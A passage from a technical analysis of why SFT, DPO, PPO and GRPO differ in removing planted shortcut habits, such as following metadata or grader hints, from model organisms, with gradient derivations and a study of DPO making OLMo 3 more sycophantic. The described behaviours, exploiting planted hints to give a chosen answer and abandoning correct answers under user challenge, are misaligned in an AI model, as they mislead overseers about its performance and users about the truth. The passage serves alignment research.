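A second sweep, which varied the sampling settings, counts directly against the report's claim. With metadata hints, eight responses per question and a high sampling temperature (which makes unlikely tokens more common), GRPO removed 100% of the habit and PPO 97%. With 16 responses per question, suppression returned to zero. With grader hints, every high-temperature setting failed. The same algorithm could therefore succeed or fail completely depending on the number of responses and the type of hint. The researchers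 suggest that the extra responses diluted the gradient. Chance seems at least as plausible, because results vary widely between seeds and more responses should normally make it easier to find one that ignores the hint.

The amount of training before the cleanup may also matter. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu gave two coding models between 1 and 5.8 epochs of SFT and then applied GRPO. For the Qwen model, the share of problems it could solve within ten attempts after GRPO fell from 81% to 48% as SFT grew longer. The five-method report always used three epochs to plant its habits. With one epoch, the habit might have been less rigid and easier for PPO and GRPO to remove.

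The amount of training compute can change how methods compare in other settings too. In *Objective Matters* (2026), models fine-tuned on the same data with six different objectives were about equally robust at small training budgets but differed at larger ones. A comparison at a single budget could miss this difference.

With these organisms and settings, the choice of method made a very large difference, and only SFT removed the shortcut every time.

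### How far the ranking carries

The researchers note that the setup favours SFT. The cleanup questions came from the same source as those used to plant the shortcut, and had the same kinds of hint but corrected answers. SFT could therefore overwrite the shortcut on the same kind of questions that had taught it, and its tendency to erase earlier behaviour, normally a drawback, helped here. A developer who finds an unwanted behaviour in a real model often doesn't know what caused it or which prompts trigger it. The researchers suggest that with generic cleanup data, SFT could lose some of its lead and reinforcement learning could do better, because it trains on the model's own outputs.

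They also call the planted habits toy-scale, because a short, recognisable cue always leads to one wrong letter. A fault that depends on context, or is tied to a useful ability, might respond quite differently to training.

SFT may also be less effective than the cleanup results above suggest. The researchers tested the cleaned models on held-out questions before the later stage of further training. The SFT-treated versions of the two small models still followed the hint 47% of the time on average, compared with the roughly 20% implied by the cleanup results. The DPO-treated versions followed it 89% of the time, compared with about 99%. On held-out questions, the gap between the methods is therefore 41 points rather than 79.

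The two sets of figures differ more for Qwen3-4B with one seed. The results after further training imply that the held-out exploit rate was about 73% after SFT and about 90% after DPO, while the cleanup results imply 31% and 99%. The report does not explain the discrepancy, and the reason is hard to guess because both sets supposedly come from questions outside the training data. If the held-out figures better predict behaviour on new questions, SFT still ranks first, but it only modestly reduced Qwen3-4B's use of the shortcut.

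The results also don't include the cleaned models' accuracy, so some of the lower exploit rates could be due to models replacing the shortcut with other wrong answers. That is unlikely for SFT, because it trained on correct answers and *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* reports good accuracy after similar training. There is no such evidence for the best PPO and GRPO runs.

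Four of the Qwen3-4B results for PPO and GRPO come from one run each, and all the GPT-OSS-20B results probably do too. The zeros for the authority habit on the small models are more reliable because each comes from three runs. The researchers describe the project as ongoing, and some of its numbers are still inconsistent. For example, the summary gives SDFT an average of 16 points, but the six results in the table average 19.

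The most puzzling figure is the DPO training loss on GPT-OSS-20B, which reportedly fell from 1.59 to −7.70. The standard DPO loss from Rafailov and colleagues cannot be negative, because it is minus the logarithm of a number between 0 and 1. The starting value is also odd, because standard DPO starts at 0.69 and a loss of 1.59 would mean that the model had already moved towards the rejected answers.

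Tinker's standard recipe does not explain these values. Thinking Machines Lab's *DPO guide* gives the usual formula and shows a loss of 0.68 at step 50 of a sample run. The worked examples in the lab's *Tutorial 403* have losses from 0.43 to 0.66. The 20B run must therefore have used a different loss or logged a different quantity under that name. One candidate is the log-probability of the rejected answer minus that of the preferred answer. This difference would start above zero in a model that favours the planted answer, and it has no lower limit.

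If the run did optimise something else, the 20B results labelled DPO came from another method, including the 68 points that were DPO's only success. DPO's average of about 1 point on the small models would be unaffected, because those results came from separate local training. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, a later paper that shares an author with the report, has no DPO or PPO runs, so it neither explains the −7.70 nor repeats the four-way comparison.

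## Why can SFT change a fixed habit that PPO and GRPO leave alone?

PPO and GRPO can reward only the answers a model gives. A model that follows the hint 999 times in 1,000 gives them almost no correct answers to reward, whereas SFT trains the model on the correct answer even if the model would never have written it. This probably explains why PPO and GRPO so often had no effect in the five-method report, though the split between seeds is harder to explain.

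### Two possible answers

Suppose a hinted question has only two possible answers, a bad one that follows the hint and a good one. The model gives the bad answer with probability $p = \sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the log-odds of the bad answer and training adjusts $z$ directly. The bad answer earns a reward of −1 and the good one +1, so the expected reward is $1 - 2p$. The SFT loss for the good answer is $-\log(1-p)$. Their gradients are

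$$\frac{d}{dz}(1-2p) = -2p(1-p), \qquad \frac{d}{dz}\big[-\log(1-p)\big] = p$$

Reinforcement learning raises the reward and SFT lowers the loss, so both push $z$ down. At $p = 0.5$, both gradients have size 0.5. At $p = 0.999$, the SFT gradient is 0.999 and the reward gradient is about 0.002, 500 times smaller. The reward gradient shrinks because the expected reward weights the good answer by its probability, $1-p$, while SFT gives that answer full weight however unlikely it is.

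The gap also affects how long training takes. If $z$ falls at a rate equal to the gradient, the time needed to bring $p$ down from its starting value to 0.5 is

$$t_{\text{SFT}} = z_0 + 1 - e^{-z_0}, \qquad t_{\text{RL}} = z_0 + \sinh z_0$$

where $z_0$ is the starting log-odds. From $p = 0.999$, SFT needs about 8 units of time and reinforcement learning about 506. From $p = 0.999999$, the figures are 15 and 500,000. Reinforcement learning also spends 89% of its 506 units getting from 0.999 to 0.99. A run that stops during that stretch looks like a complete failure, and one that continues a little longer can look like a complete success.

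Real language models can give far more than two answers, but a similar limit applies to them. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that the expected-reward gradient for a prompt must be small whenever the standard deviation of the model's rewards on that prompt is small, even if the average reward is poor. In the two-answer case, the standard deviation is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, or about 0.06 at $p = 0.999$.

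The same team tested the effect without sampling. They used small image and text classifiers with so few labels that they could compute the expected gradient exactly, so a run could not fail merely because it never sampled the right label. They trained the classifiers on several random labels per example, then rewarded one label. For some examples, the classifier had not learned to give the rewarded label. Reinforcement learning still could not reach a high reward on these examples in a reasonable time, while SFT did so quickly.

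Those experiments mixed hard examples with easier ones. This matters because the optimiser, Adam, rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients. If some examples in a batch have large gradients, Adam does little to amplify the small gradients from the rest. In a model organism, nearly every hinted question has a small gradient, so Adam could in principle offset much of the 500-fold gap. But it cannot amplify a gradient of exactly zero, which GRPO often produces.

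### GRPO groups without a good answer

GRPO estimates the gradient from a group of $n$ sampled responses. If each response is bad with probability $p$, all $n$ are bad with probability $p^n$, and when that happens the reward gives no gradient.

| Probability of the bad answer | SFT gradient | Reward gradient | Groups of 8 that are all bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 43% |
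| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.020 | 92% |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.002 | 99.2% |

Aphale and Liu calculated the minimum success rate a model needs for at least half of its groups to contain both good and bad answers. This threshold is 16% for groups of 4, 8.3% for groups of 8, 4.2% for groups of 16 and 2.1% for groups of 32. Each doubling of the group size roughly halves the threshold, so larger groups help a model that succeeds 5% of the time much more than one that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts.

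GRPO partly compensates by giving rare successes a large advantage, about 2.6 when one response in a group of eight is good. Such a group lowers $z$ by 0.33, about a third as much as SFT would on the same question. But at $p = 0.999$, fewer than 1% of groups contain a good response, so the average push is almost 400 times smaller than with SFT. If GRPO changes a rigid habit at all, it therefore does so in rare, fairly large steps.

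Groups with identical rewards are also common in ordinary training. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, logged a standard GRPO run on the MATH problems with groups of eight. In 58.77% of the 16,882 steps, every response in the group earned the same reward, and this share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% near the end. Some of those groups were presumably all correct, with little left to teach, and the other 41% of steps still had a useful signal. A planted habit is a much more extreme case, because nearly all of its groups are uniformly bad.

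### Does this explain the split between seeds?

The five-method report includes a direct check on how rigid its organisms were. The researchers sampled eight responses to each of 30 hinted questions at four temperatures and counted the questions on which at least one response avoided the planted answer:

| Organism | Temperature 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, seed 42 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
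| Llama-3.2-3B, seed 456 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen3-4B, seed 42 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros at normal temperatures fit the theory, as does Qwen3-4B's row, since PPO and GRPO never worked on that model. The two Llama rows do not explain why GRPO worked well with seed 42 and not at all with seed 456. The two organisms look equally rigid, and if anything, the seed 456 organism gave slightly more varied answers.

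Luck in sampling could still explain the split. In the two-answer model, a temperature of $T$ replaces $z$ with $z/T$, so results at high temperature give a rough estimate of behaviour at temperature 1. The Llama organisms avoided the planted answer on 5 of 60 questions at temperature 2, which implies that they would avoid it about once in 8,000 responses at temperature 1. A run with eight responses to each of 2,000 questions would then include about two such responses on average, with a 15% chance of including none.

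With so few successes, one run could find a good answer early and another could find none. Each success also makes the next more likely, if the update weakens the habit on other hinted questions too. Results would then tend to be near zero or very high, as most were. This is only a plausible explanation. The estimate rests on five questions and could easily be wrong by a factor of five or ten. It also counts any answer other than the planted one as a success, although many of those would be wrong and earn no reward. The seed may also have affected the organism itself in ways that a test on 30 questions could not detect.

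The report's sweep of sampling settings fits this explanation less well, because GRPO succeeded with eight responses per question and failed with 16. The researchers blame dilution, and in the two-answer model a single good response does push $z$ down less in a group of 16 (by 0.24) than in a group of eight (by 0.33). But doubling the group size also nearly doubles the chance of finding a good response, so the average push should grow by almost half. Repeating both settings with several seeds would show whether the run with 16 responses was unlucky.

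Larger groups caused no such damage in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, where GRPO left the broad-trigger organism with a misalignment rate of 0.25% using groups of 8 and 0.50% using groups of 24. That organism gave misaligned answers only about 30% of the time before treatment, so most groups would have contained both aligned and misaligned answers.

Raising the temperature is an unreliable remedy, because a model needs some probability on correct answers in particular, and more varied answers are not necessarily better. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, Razin and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 1 to 2.5 lowered the average training reward from 0.10 to 0.04. Aphale and Liu saw something similar with label smoothing, which makes SFT spread some probability evenly over all tokens. It made one model's output more varied, but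 GRPO then gave the worst result in their study.

### Would a learned value estimate help PPO?

PPO with a value function compares each response's reward with the value function's prediction, not with other responses in a group, so a batch of identical bad answers can still give nonzero advantages. Suppose every response earns −1 and the value function, still poorly trained, predicts 0. Every advantage is then −1, and training makes the bad answer less likely. But the gradient on $z$ has size only $1-p$, or 0.001 at $p = 0.999$, because $\log p$ barely changes with $z$ when $p$ is close to 1. Once the value function learns to predict −1, the advantages become zero and so does the gradient.

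If a good answer does turn up, an accurate value function gives it an advantage of about 2, so PPO can also amplify a rare find. On average, though, the value function makes no difference to the direction or size of the push. For any prediction $b$ that depends only on the prompt, the expected gradient in the two-answer model is

$$p(-1-b)(1-p) + (1-p)(1-b)(-p) = -2p(1-p)$$

which is the same as before. A good prediction reduces the noise from one batch to the next, but it does not tell the model what the correct answer is.

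Razin and colleagues proved that their limit also applies to PPO's clipped objective, and they found the effect in PPO experiments. In three of the seven text-generation datasets they tested, many prompts had low rewards with almost no variation. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between a prompt's initial variation in reward and the later change in its average reward was 0.48 for PPO and 0.05 for SFT. PPO mostly improved rewards on prompts where the model already gave answers of varying quality.

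The PPO runs in the five-method report probably did not use a value function. The report attributes the failures of both PPO and GRPO to zero "group-relative advantages", which are part of GRPO. Its largest model ran on Tinker, where the PPO loss is a clipped probability ratio multiplied by an advantage, according to Thinking Machines' Tinker documentation. The user has to supply the advantages, which Thinking Machines' tutorial *loss functions* lists among the required inputs. The runs labelled PPO were therefore most likely GRPO with a somewhat different loss. That would explain why the two methods had such similar results, and it means that the report provides little evidence about PPO with a learned value function.

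Other work suggests that ordinary PPO also tends to strengthen what a model already does. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on mathematics solutions in several recognisable formats, then applied PPO with a reward for correct answers. The models soon wrote almost entirely in one format. In one case, PPO switched a model from a format it had used 62% of the time to a more accurate one it had used 28% of the time. When the researchers doubled the amount of the more common format in the original training data, PPO made that format dominant instead, and accuracy fell. So PPO can promote a minority behaviour, at least when the model already shows it in about a quarter of its answers, but it does not always promote the more accurate one.

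### A short SFT stage before reinforcement learning

Developers can avoid this problem by running SFT briefly before reinforcement learning. SFT does not have to remove the habit completely, because GRPO can remove the rest of it once enough groups contain a good answer. Lowering $p$ from 0.999 to 0.9 reduces the exploit rate by only about 10 percentage points, but it raises the share of groups of eight with at least one good answer from 0.8% to 57%.

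A small number of worked answers can be enough. On NarrativeQA, PPO alone reached an average training reward of 0.10, and PPO after a full SFT stage reached 0.54. When Razin and colleagues cut the SFT stage to 40% of its steps and 1% of its labelled examples, PPO still reached 96% of the reward it had reached after the full stage. But part of the task was to answer the question instead of continuing the text, and a model may need fewer examples to learn that than to drop a planted habit.

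*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* reports that one epoch of SFT made GRPO work on Qwen3-4B, and explains this by the same mechanism. But lack of variation can't fully explain that case. Before treatment, the model organism answered 9.7% of hinted test questions correctly. If it had the same chance on every training question, about a third of its groups of four would have contained a correct answer. GRPO without the SFT stage also cut its accuracy on questions without hints from 46.8% to 25.1%, whereas a run with no gradient would have left it unchanged. The updates therefore did some harm, perhaps through noise from the few groups that contained both correct and incorrect answers.

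A long SFT stage can create the same problem that a short one solves. Aphale and Liu's Qwen coding model did worse under GRPO the longer its SFT stage had been. The extra SFT raised its success rate before GRPO from 15% to 19% but made its answers less varied. During GRPO, the success rate of the longest-trained version fell to 2%, at which point about 85% of its groups would give no gradient. Adding a KL penalty did not solve the problem. A 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model started with success rates of 35% to 41%, well above the threshold, and improved under GRPO however long its SFT stage had been. The safest time to switch from SFT is probably soon after good answers start to appear regularly.

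Researchers can also add the correct answer during reinforcement learning. In *S-GRPO*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) do this only when every response in a group fails. They replace one response with a reference answer and give it the maximum reward, so it gets the same advantage as if the model had found it. In the two-answer model with groups of eight, this would produce a push about a third as strong as SFT's on every question where the model fails, and this push would stop once the model began to succeed by itself. The researchers developed the method for questions about images, so its effect on planted habits is unknown. Like SFT, it requires a correct worked answer.

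### What SFT can cost

SFT can weaken abilities that have nothing to do with the habit, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, using many settings for both SFT and GRPO, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. At equal scores on the new task, SFT had caused substantial forgetting, while GRPO, even without a KL penalty, had caused almost none.

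Their explanation is that many policies can solve a task, and on-policy training tends to find one close to the starting model. The KL divergence between the starting and trained models, measured on the new task, accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting in their language models and 96% in a small image classifier. On the chemistry task, on-policy training reduced forgetting whether or not it used wrong answers. For the image classifier, they could work out which correct labels required the smallest change from the starting model. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so forgetting depends on the examples as well as the method.

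This advantage of reinforcement learning may be smaller for removing a rigid habit, because no solution is close to the starting model. Moving $p$ from 0.999 to 0.01 gives a KL divergence of about 4.6 on the hinted question, whichever method is used. Shenfeld and colleagues also proved, for a simplified setting, that reinforcement learning ends at the closest policy that earns full reward. The proof does not limit how long that takes, and for a rigid habit it can take impractically long.

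Most work from 2026 finds that SFT causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning, but the reason is disputed. In *GFT* (2026), SFT moved a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model furthest from its starting point and weakened its general reasoning most, while GRPO largely preserved that reasoning. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the model trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier skill despite a larger KL divergence on the new task, so that divergence cannot be the only cause of forgetting. SFT and reinforcement learning did similar damage when they had changed the model only a little, so a short SFT stage may cause little extra forgetting.

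The learning rate may matter more than whether a model trains on its own responses (on-policy) or on fixed ones. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) compares the two in distillation, which trains one model to match another's probabilities. Performance on unrelated tasks changed by at most 1.3 points at a low learning rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at a high one. At the same learning rate, training on fixed responses usually caused slightly less forgetting than on-policy training. Reinforcement learning is also sensitive to the learning rate. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), standard runs collapsed at rates of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and above, while runs that also reused earlier successful responses remained stable.

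The choice of SFT examples also affects how much a model forgets. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes training a Qwen model and a Gemma model on answers from a larger Qwen model. The Gemma model forgot more, probably because the answers were less like its own. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows mathematically that training on correct answers can cause forgetting even in a very simple classifier, because SFT copies their style along with their content. This suggests that a developer removing a habit would cause less forgetting by using corrected answers written in the model's usual style.

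Mixing in examples of behaviour worth keeping should also help. In the simple mathematical model of *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), SFT on new data alone eventually eliminates the old behaviour, while including a share of old data preserves it in the same proportion. A developer can therefore include ordinary questions without hints and leave out every example of hint-following. Checking for drift only on the hinted questions isn't enough. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that staying close to the old model on new data protects old skills only if the two kinds of data are similar.

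The planted-hint experiments show little sign of such damage. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on questions without hints was 46.8% just before SFT and 47.4% after it, while GPT-OSS-20B's rose from 45.5% to 57.2%, almost its original level. But those test questions came from the same collection as the SFT examples, so they could easily miss losses in other skills.

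## When does DPO remove a behaviour, and when does it leave or add one?

DPO should avoid the problem that stops PPO and GRPO, because its training pairs contain the correct answer and the model doesn't have to find it by sampling. Yet DPO barely changed the planted habits in eight of the five-method report's nine conditions. The researchers attribute this to margin saturation, in which the loss gets close to its minimum before the model's answers change. This can happen, but it does not explain all of those failures. In other work, DPO has corrected a fault better than SFT or GRPO did, and it has also added an unintended fault.

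### Margin saturation

Suppose a model gives the planted answer to a hinted question 99.9999% of the time and the correct answer one time in a million. DPO raises the correct answer to one in a thousand, so the planted answer falls to 99.9%. The log-ratio margin is the preference margin before multiplication by $\beta$:

$$m = h(x, y_w) - h(x, y_l)$$

Here $m$ is about 6.9, because the correct answer has become 1,000 times as likely and the planted answer's probability has hardly changed. At $\beta = 1$, the loss $-\log \sigma(\beta m)$ has fallen from 0.69 to 0.001, which looks like almost complete success, but the model still gives the planted answer 999 times in 1,000.

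Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, showed that if the starting model makes the rejected response $e^c$ times as likely as the preferred one, the loss on that pair must fall below $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$ before the preferred response becomes more likely than the rejected one. In the example, $c$ is 13.8.

The two-answer model from the previous section shows how long this takes. DPO's gradient on the log-odds of the bad answer is $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$, which starts at $\beta/2$ and shrinks as the margin grows. The time until the two answers are equally likely is

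$$t_{\text{DPO}} = \frac{c}{\beta} + \frac{e^{\beta c} - 1}{\beta^2}$$

| $\beta$ | Loss when the correct answer reaches 0.1% | Loss when the answers are equally likely | Time to reach that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 2,900 |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 440 |
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.001 | 4,000 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 |

DPO is therefore slower than SFT (15 units) at every $\beta$, but it is as slow as reinforcement learning (500,000 units) only at high $\beta$.

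Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect in real training when they used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on human preferences between chatbot responses. When validation loss was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it had originally ranked wrongly. Most of the improvement came from widening the gap between the two responses in pairs it already ranked correctly. The responses were long and some of the labels were ambiguous, so a single wrong letter may be easier to correct, but a model organism starts with a far stronger preference for the wrong answer.

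Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, proved that DPO shares the goal of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty only if the reference model is not too strongly in favour of the rejected response. With a reward gap of $\Delta r$ between the two responses, the condition is

$$c < \frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

If the correct answer gets a reward of 1 and the planted one gets 0, the example fails this test at $\beta = 0.1$, because 13.8 is more than 10. The policy with the best balance of reward and KL penalty would still give the planted answer about 98% of the time. A penalty this strong would keep PPO or GRPO from removing the habit even if the training worked perfectly.

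Saturation slows DPO down but does not limit what it can do. If one response in a pair is always preferred, a larger margin always lowers the loss a little further, so enough training would reverse any ranking. The five-method report overstates the result when it describes the amount of hint-following as "provably unchanged" while the loss converges.

### What else could explain the zeros?

Saturation could explain why the report's 36-run DPO sweep failed at $\beta$ values of 0.5 and 1. But training still had plenty of signal at 0.1 and 0.01. Once the correct answer's probability has risen to one in a thousand, the pair keeps two-thirds of its original influence on training at 0.1, where the loss is 0.41, and 97% at 0.01. The Llama organisms were probably also less rigid than the example, since they seemed to give something other than the planted answer about once in 8,000 responses.

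The final training loss of these runs would help show what happened. A loss of 0.01 at $\beta = 0.1$ would mean a log-ratio margin of 46, which is enough to reverse almost any behaviour. The model must then have gained that margin without changing its answer. A loss near 0.5 would mean the model had hardly changed.

DPO's gradient is proportional to $\beta$, so at $\beta = 0.01$ it starts out 100 times smaller than at $\beta = 1$. This is one reason a model might move so little, but Adam largely cancels a constant factor like this. If all the pairs saturate together, Adam would also offset part of the effect of saturation.

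A more likely cause is that the updates were too few or too small. Developers often use lower learning rates for DPO than for SFT (10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁶ in the OLMo experiments described below). The sweep kept the learning rate fixed, so even its ten-epoch runs may have stopped too early. The only run with any effect, a fall of 0.6 points, combined the smallest $\beta$ with the longest training. We would expect this if the runs needed more time, although such a small change could be chance.

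Counting only the model's most likely answer can also hide progress. If the planted answer's probability falls from 99.9999% to 60%, it is still the most likely answer, so the exploit rate stays at 100%.

Finally, the model may have gained its margin on tokens other than the final letter. The loss adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a response, so if the preferred and rejected responses also differ in wording, the model can lower the loss by changing its wording. It can also make the exact rejected response very unlikely and still give the planted answer in slightly different words.

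### Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss can fall while both responses lose probability, as long as the rejected one loses more. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to as low as 3%, averaged over ten prompts, and harmless variants such as "yes" took its place. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and the probability of "Yes" rose.

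A language model stores a vector for each token, and DPO moves the model in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the two vectors have much in common, so the subtraction removes a lot of what makes "No" likely. What remains can point towards an unrelated or opposite word.

For longer responses, the researchers measured similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

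$$\text{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the preferred and rejected responses. Pairs with higher scores caused larger falls in the preferred response's probability. Counting how many characters differed did not predict these falls.

Displacement can make a model much less safe. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests more often, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals, so the training mostly lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall. Adding an SFT term, which directly rewards a high probability for the preferred response, also prevented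 it, but filtering the pairs by CHES score raised the refusal rate more.

In a model organism, the preferred answer starts with almost no probability, so the result depends on where the planted answer's probability goes if DPO lowers it. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a "squeezing effect", in which DPO training moves probability from all other responses to the response the model is already most confident in, excluding the rejected one. On a hinted question, that response could be the planted letter in a different format, or another wrong option, which would count as a success if measured by exploit rate.

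Researchers in 2026 have mostly looked for ways to limit displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked preferred responses that lost probability in the first epoch. In one setting, 36% of them kept losing probability in every epoch up to the fourth under DPO, compared with 2% under SquaredPO, a modified loss. *ACPO* (2026) reports milder displacement in models that handle images and text. The preferred responses gained probability early, then lost most of that gain, but still ended more likely than they started. A modified loss that mainly pushes down the rejected response preserved more of the gain.

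Adding an SFT term to DPO seems to help keep the preferred responses likely, although the evidence is incomplete. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), the probability of the preferred responses barely changed during DPO with such a term, and nearly all of the margin came from making the rejected responses less likely. The study had no comparison run without the term. The models still lost some of their abilities, so keeping the preferred response likely does not prevent every kind of damage.

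### A fault that DPO corrects well

Language models sometimes ignore a document in the prompt when it contradicts what they have memorised. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B in nine ways and measured how often it followed the document, counting only answers that matched either the document or the model's memory.

| Training | Answers that follow the document |
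|---|---|
| None | 55.8% |
| GRPO, five variants | 56.3% to 59.5% |
| SFT on conflicting documents | 62.0% |
| DPO | 64.6% |

DPO's lead over SFT is small on this test. On questions like those in the training data, DPO raised one model's rate from 58.6% to 96.4%, and four other models of up to 7 billion parameters reached 94% to 98%.

The comparison favours DPO. DPO trained on 4,500 pairs that directly targeted the fault, while SFT had 1,500 examples. Four of the five GRPO variants trained on ordinary questions without conflicts, with rewards that did not directly target the fault. The fifth rewarded answers from the conflicting document but gained less than one point, and it was run only once. For about 61% of GRPO's training questions, every answer in the group received the same reward. A short SFT stage on 200 examples left that share almost unchanged, and GRPO then added only 0.1 points.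 This suggests that an SFT stage helps GRPO only if it makes the answers within groups more varied.

Even so, the result shows that DPO can change behaviour a great deal when the model already behaves well fairly often. Before training, the five models followed the document 36% to 59% of the time. If the 1.5-billion-parameter model's rate were its probability of following the document on a single question, raising it from 58.6% to 96.4% would take a log-ratio margin of only 2.9. At that margin and the study's $\beta$ of 0.5, the loss would still be about 0.21, far from saturation. The organism in the earlier example needs a margin of 13.8 just to make the correct answer as likely as the planted one.

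DPO also seems to have strengthened an ability the model already had. Gupta and Gupta found a direction in the untrained model's internal activity that distinguished following the document from relying on memory. Adding that direction to the untrained model's activity produced 35% of DPO's gain.

Training a model to favour the prompt over its memory might make it follow planted hints more, because a planted hint is also text in the prompt that contradicts the model's memory.

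### How DPO made OLMo 3 more sycophantic

OLMo 3's training data and intermediate versions are public, so researchers can see at which stage a behaviour appeared. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) challenged the 7-billion-parameter model's correct answers to 1,000 questions with remarks such as "Are you sure?" The model abandoned 12% of its correct answers after SFT and 32% after DPO. The later reinforcement learning left the rate about the same.

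The DPO data did not obviously favour giving in to users. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and the researchers found none in which the model wrongly gave in to a user. A judge scored the preferred responses as slightly less agreeable than the rejected ones. When only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, that response was preferred just 10.6% of the time.

The cause appears to be the difference between the models that wrote the responses. In nearly half the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred response and the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model gives way to users about 14% of the time and the smaller one 0.6%. DPO's implied reward is a log-ratio, and the reward that best explains such pairs is

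$$r(y) \propto \log \frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the two writers give to a response. The trained model therefore learns whatever distinguishes one writer from the other, including habits that no single response makes visible. It can even exaggerate the difference, since OLMo 3 ended up more sycophantic than either writer.

Blank and colleagues tested this by training 15 models on responses from different pairs of writers. The log-ratio of the writers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Swapping the labels, so that the smaller Qwen model's responses became the preferred ones, cut the trained model's sycophancy rate to 0.6%. But its accuracy on exam questions fell from 56% to 39%, largely because many answers ran too long and were cut off, so this would be a poor remedy.

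Learning from the contrast between the two models' responses raises sycophancy more than learning from the preferred responses alone. SFT on the preferred responses raised it less than half as much as DPO did, while six other methods that learn from good and bad examples raised it at least as much as DPO. But in Tülu 3, an earlier open model trained on responses from a wider mix of models, the DPO stage lowered the sycophancy rate from 11% to 7%. When the researchers replaced the Tülu responses with ones from the two Qwen models, the rate rose to 27%.

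These figures exclude challenges in which the user proposes a particular wrong answer. When the user did propose one, OLMo 3 gave in about 97% of the time both before and after DPO. Planted hints also include a particular answer, so the increase from 12% to 32% is weak evidence of how DPO would affect hint-following.

Removing bad examples does not solve the problem, because the signal is spread across the whole dataset. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 of the most suspicious pairs with little effect. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, instead changed the training itself. They found a direction in the model's internal activity associated with sycophancy, then added a penalty to the DPO loss whenever the preference margin depended on that direction:

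$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu^2\big]$$

Here $\nu$ measures how much the margin depends on the direction, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With the penalty, sycophancy stayed close to its level after SFT, and the model kept nearly all of DPO's gains on other benchmarks. The method worked on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Data filtering, changes to the reward and special training prompts did little better than lowering the learning rate, which reduces both sycophancy and the useful gains. But the penalty requires access to the model's internals, and developers have to know which fault to look for.

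### DPO and PPO on safety data

In an earlier comparison with PPO, how well DPO worked also depended on who wrote the responses. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on human judgements of which responses were safer or more helpful. Separate models scored the results, with helpfulness measured relative to a published safety-trained model.

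| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO after that | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Four rounds of DPO on newly written responses | 99.9% | −2.96 |
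| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

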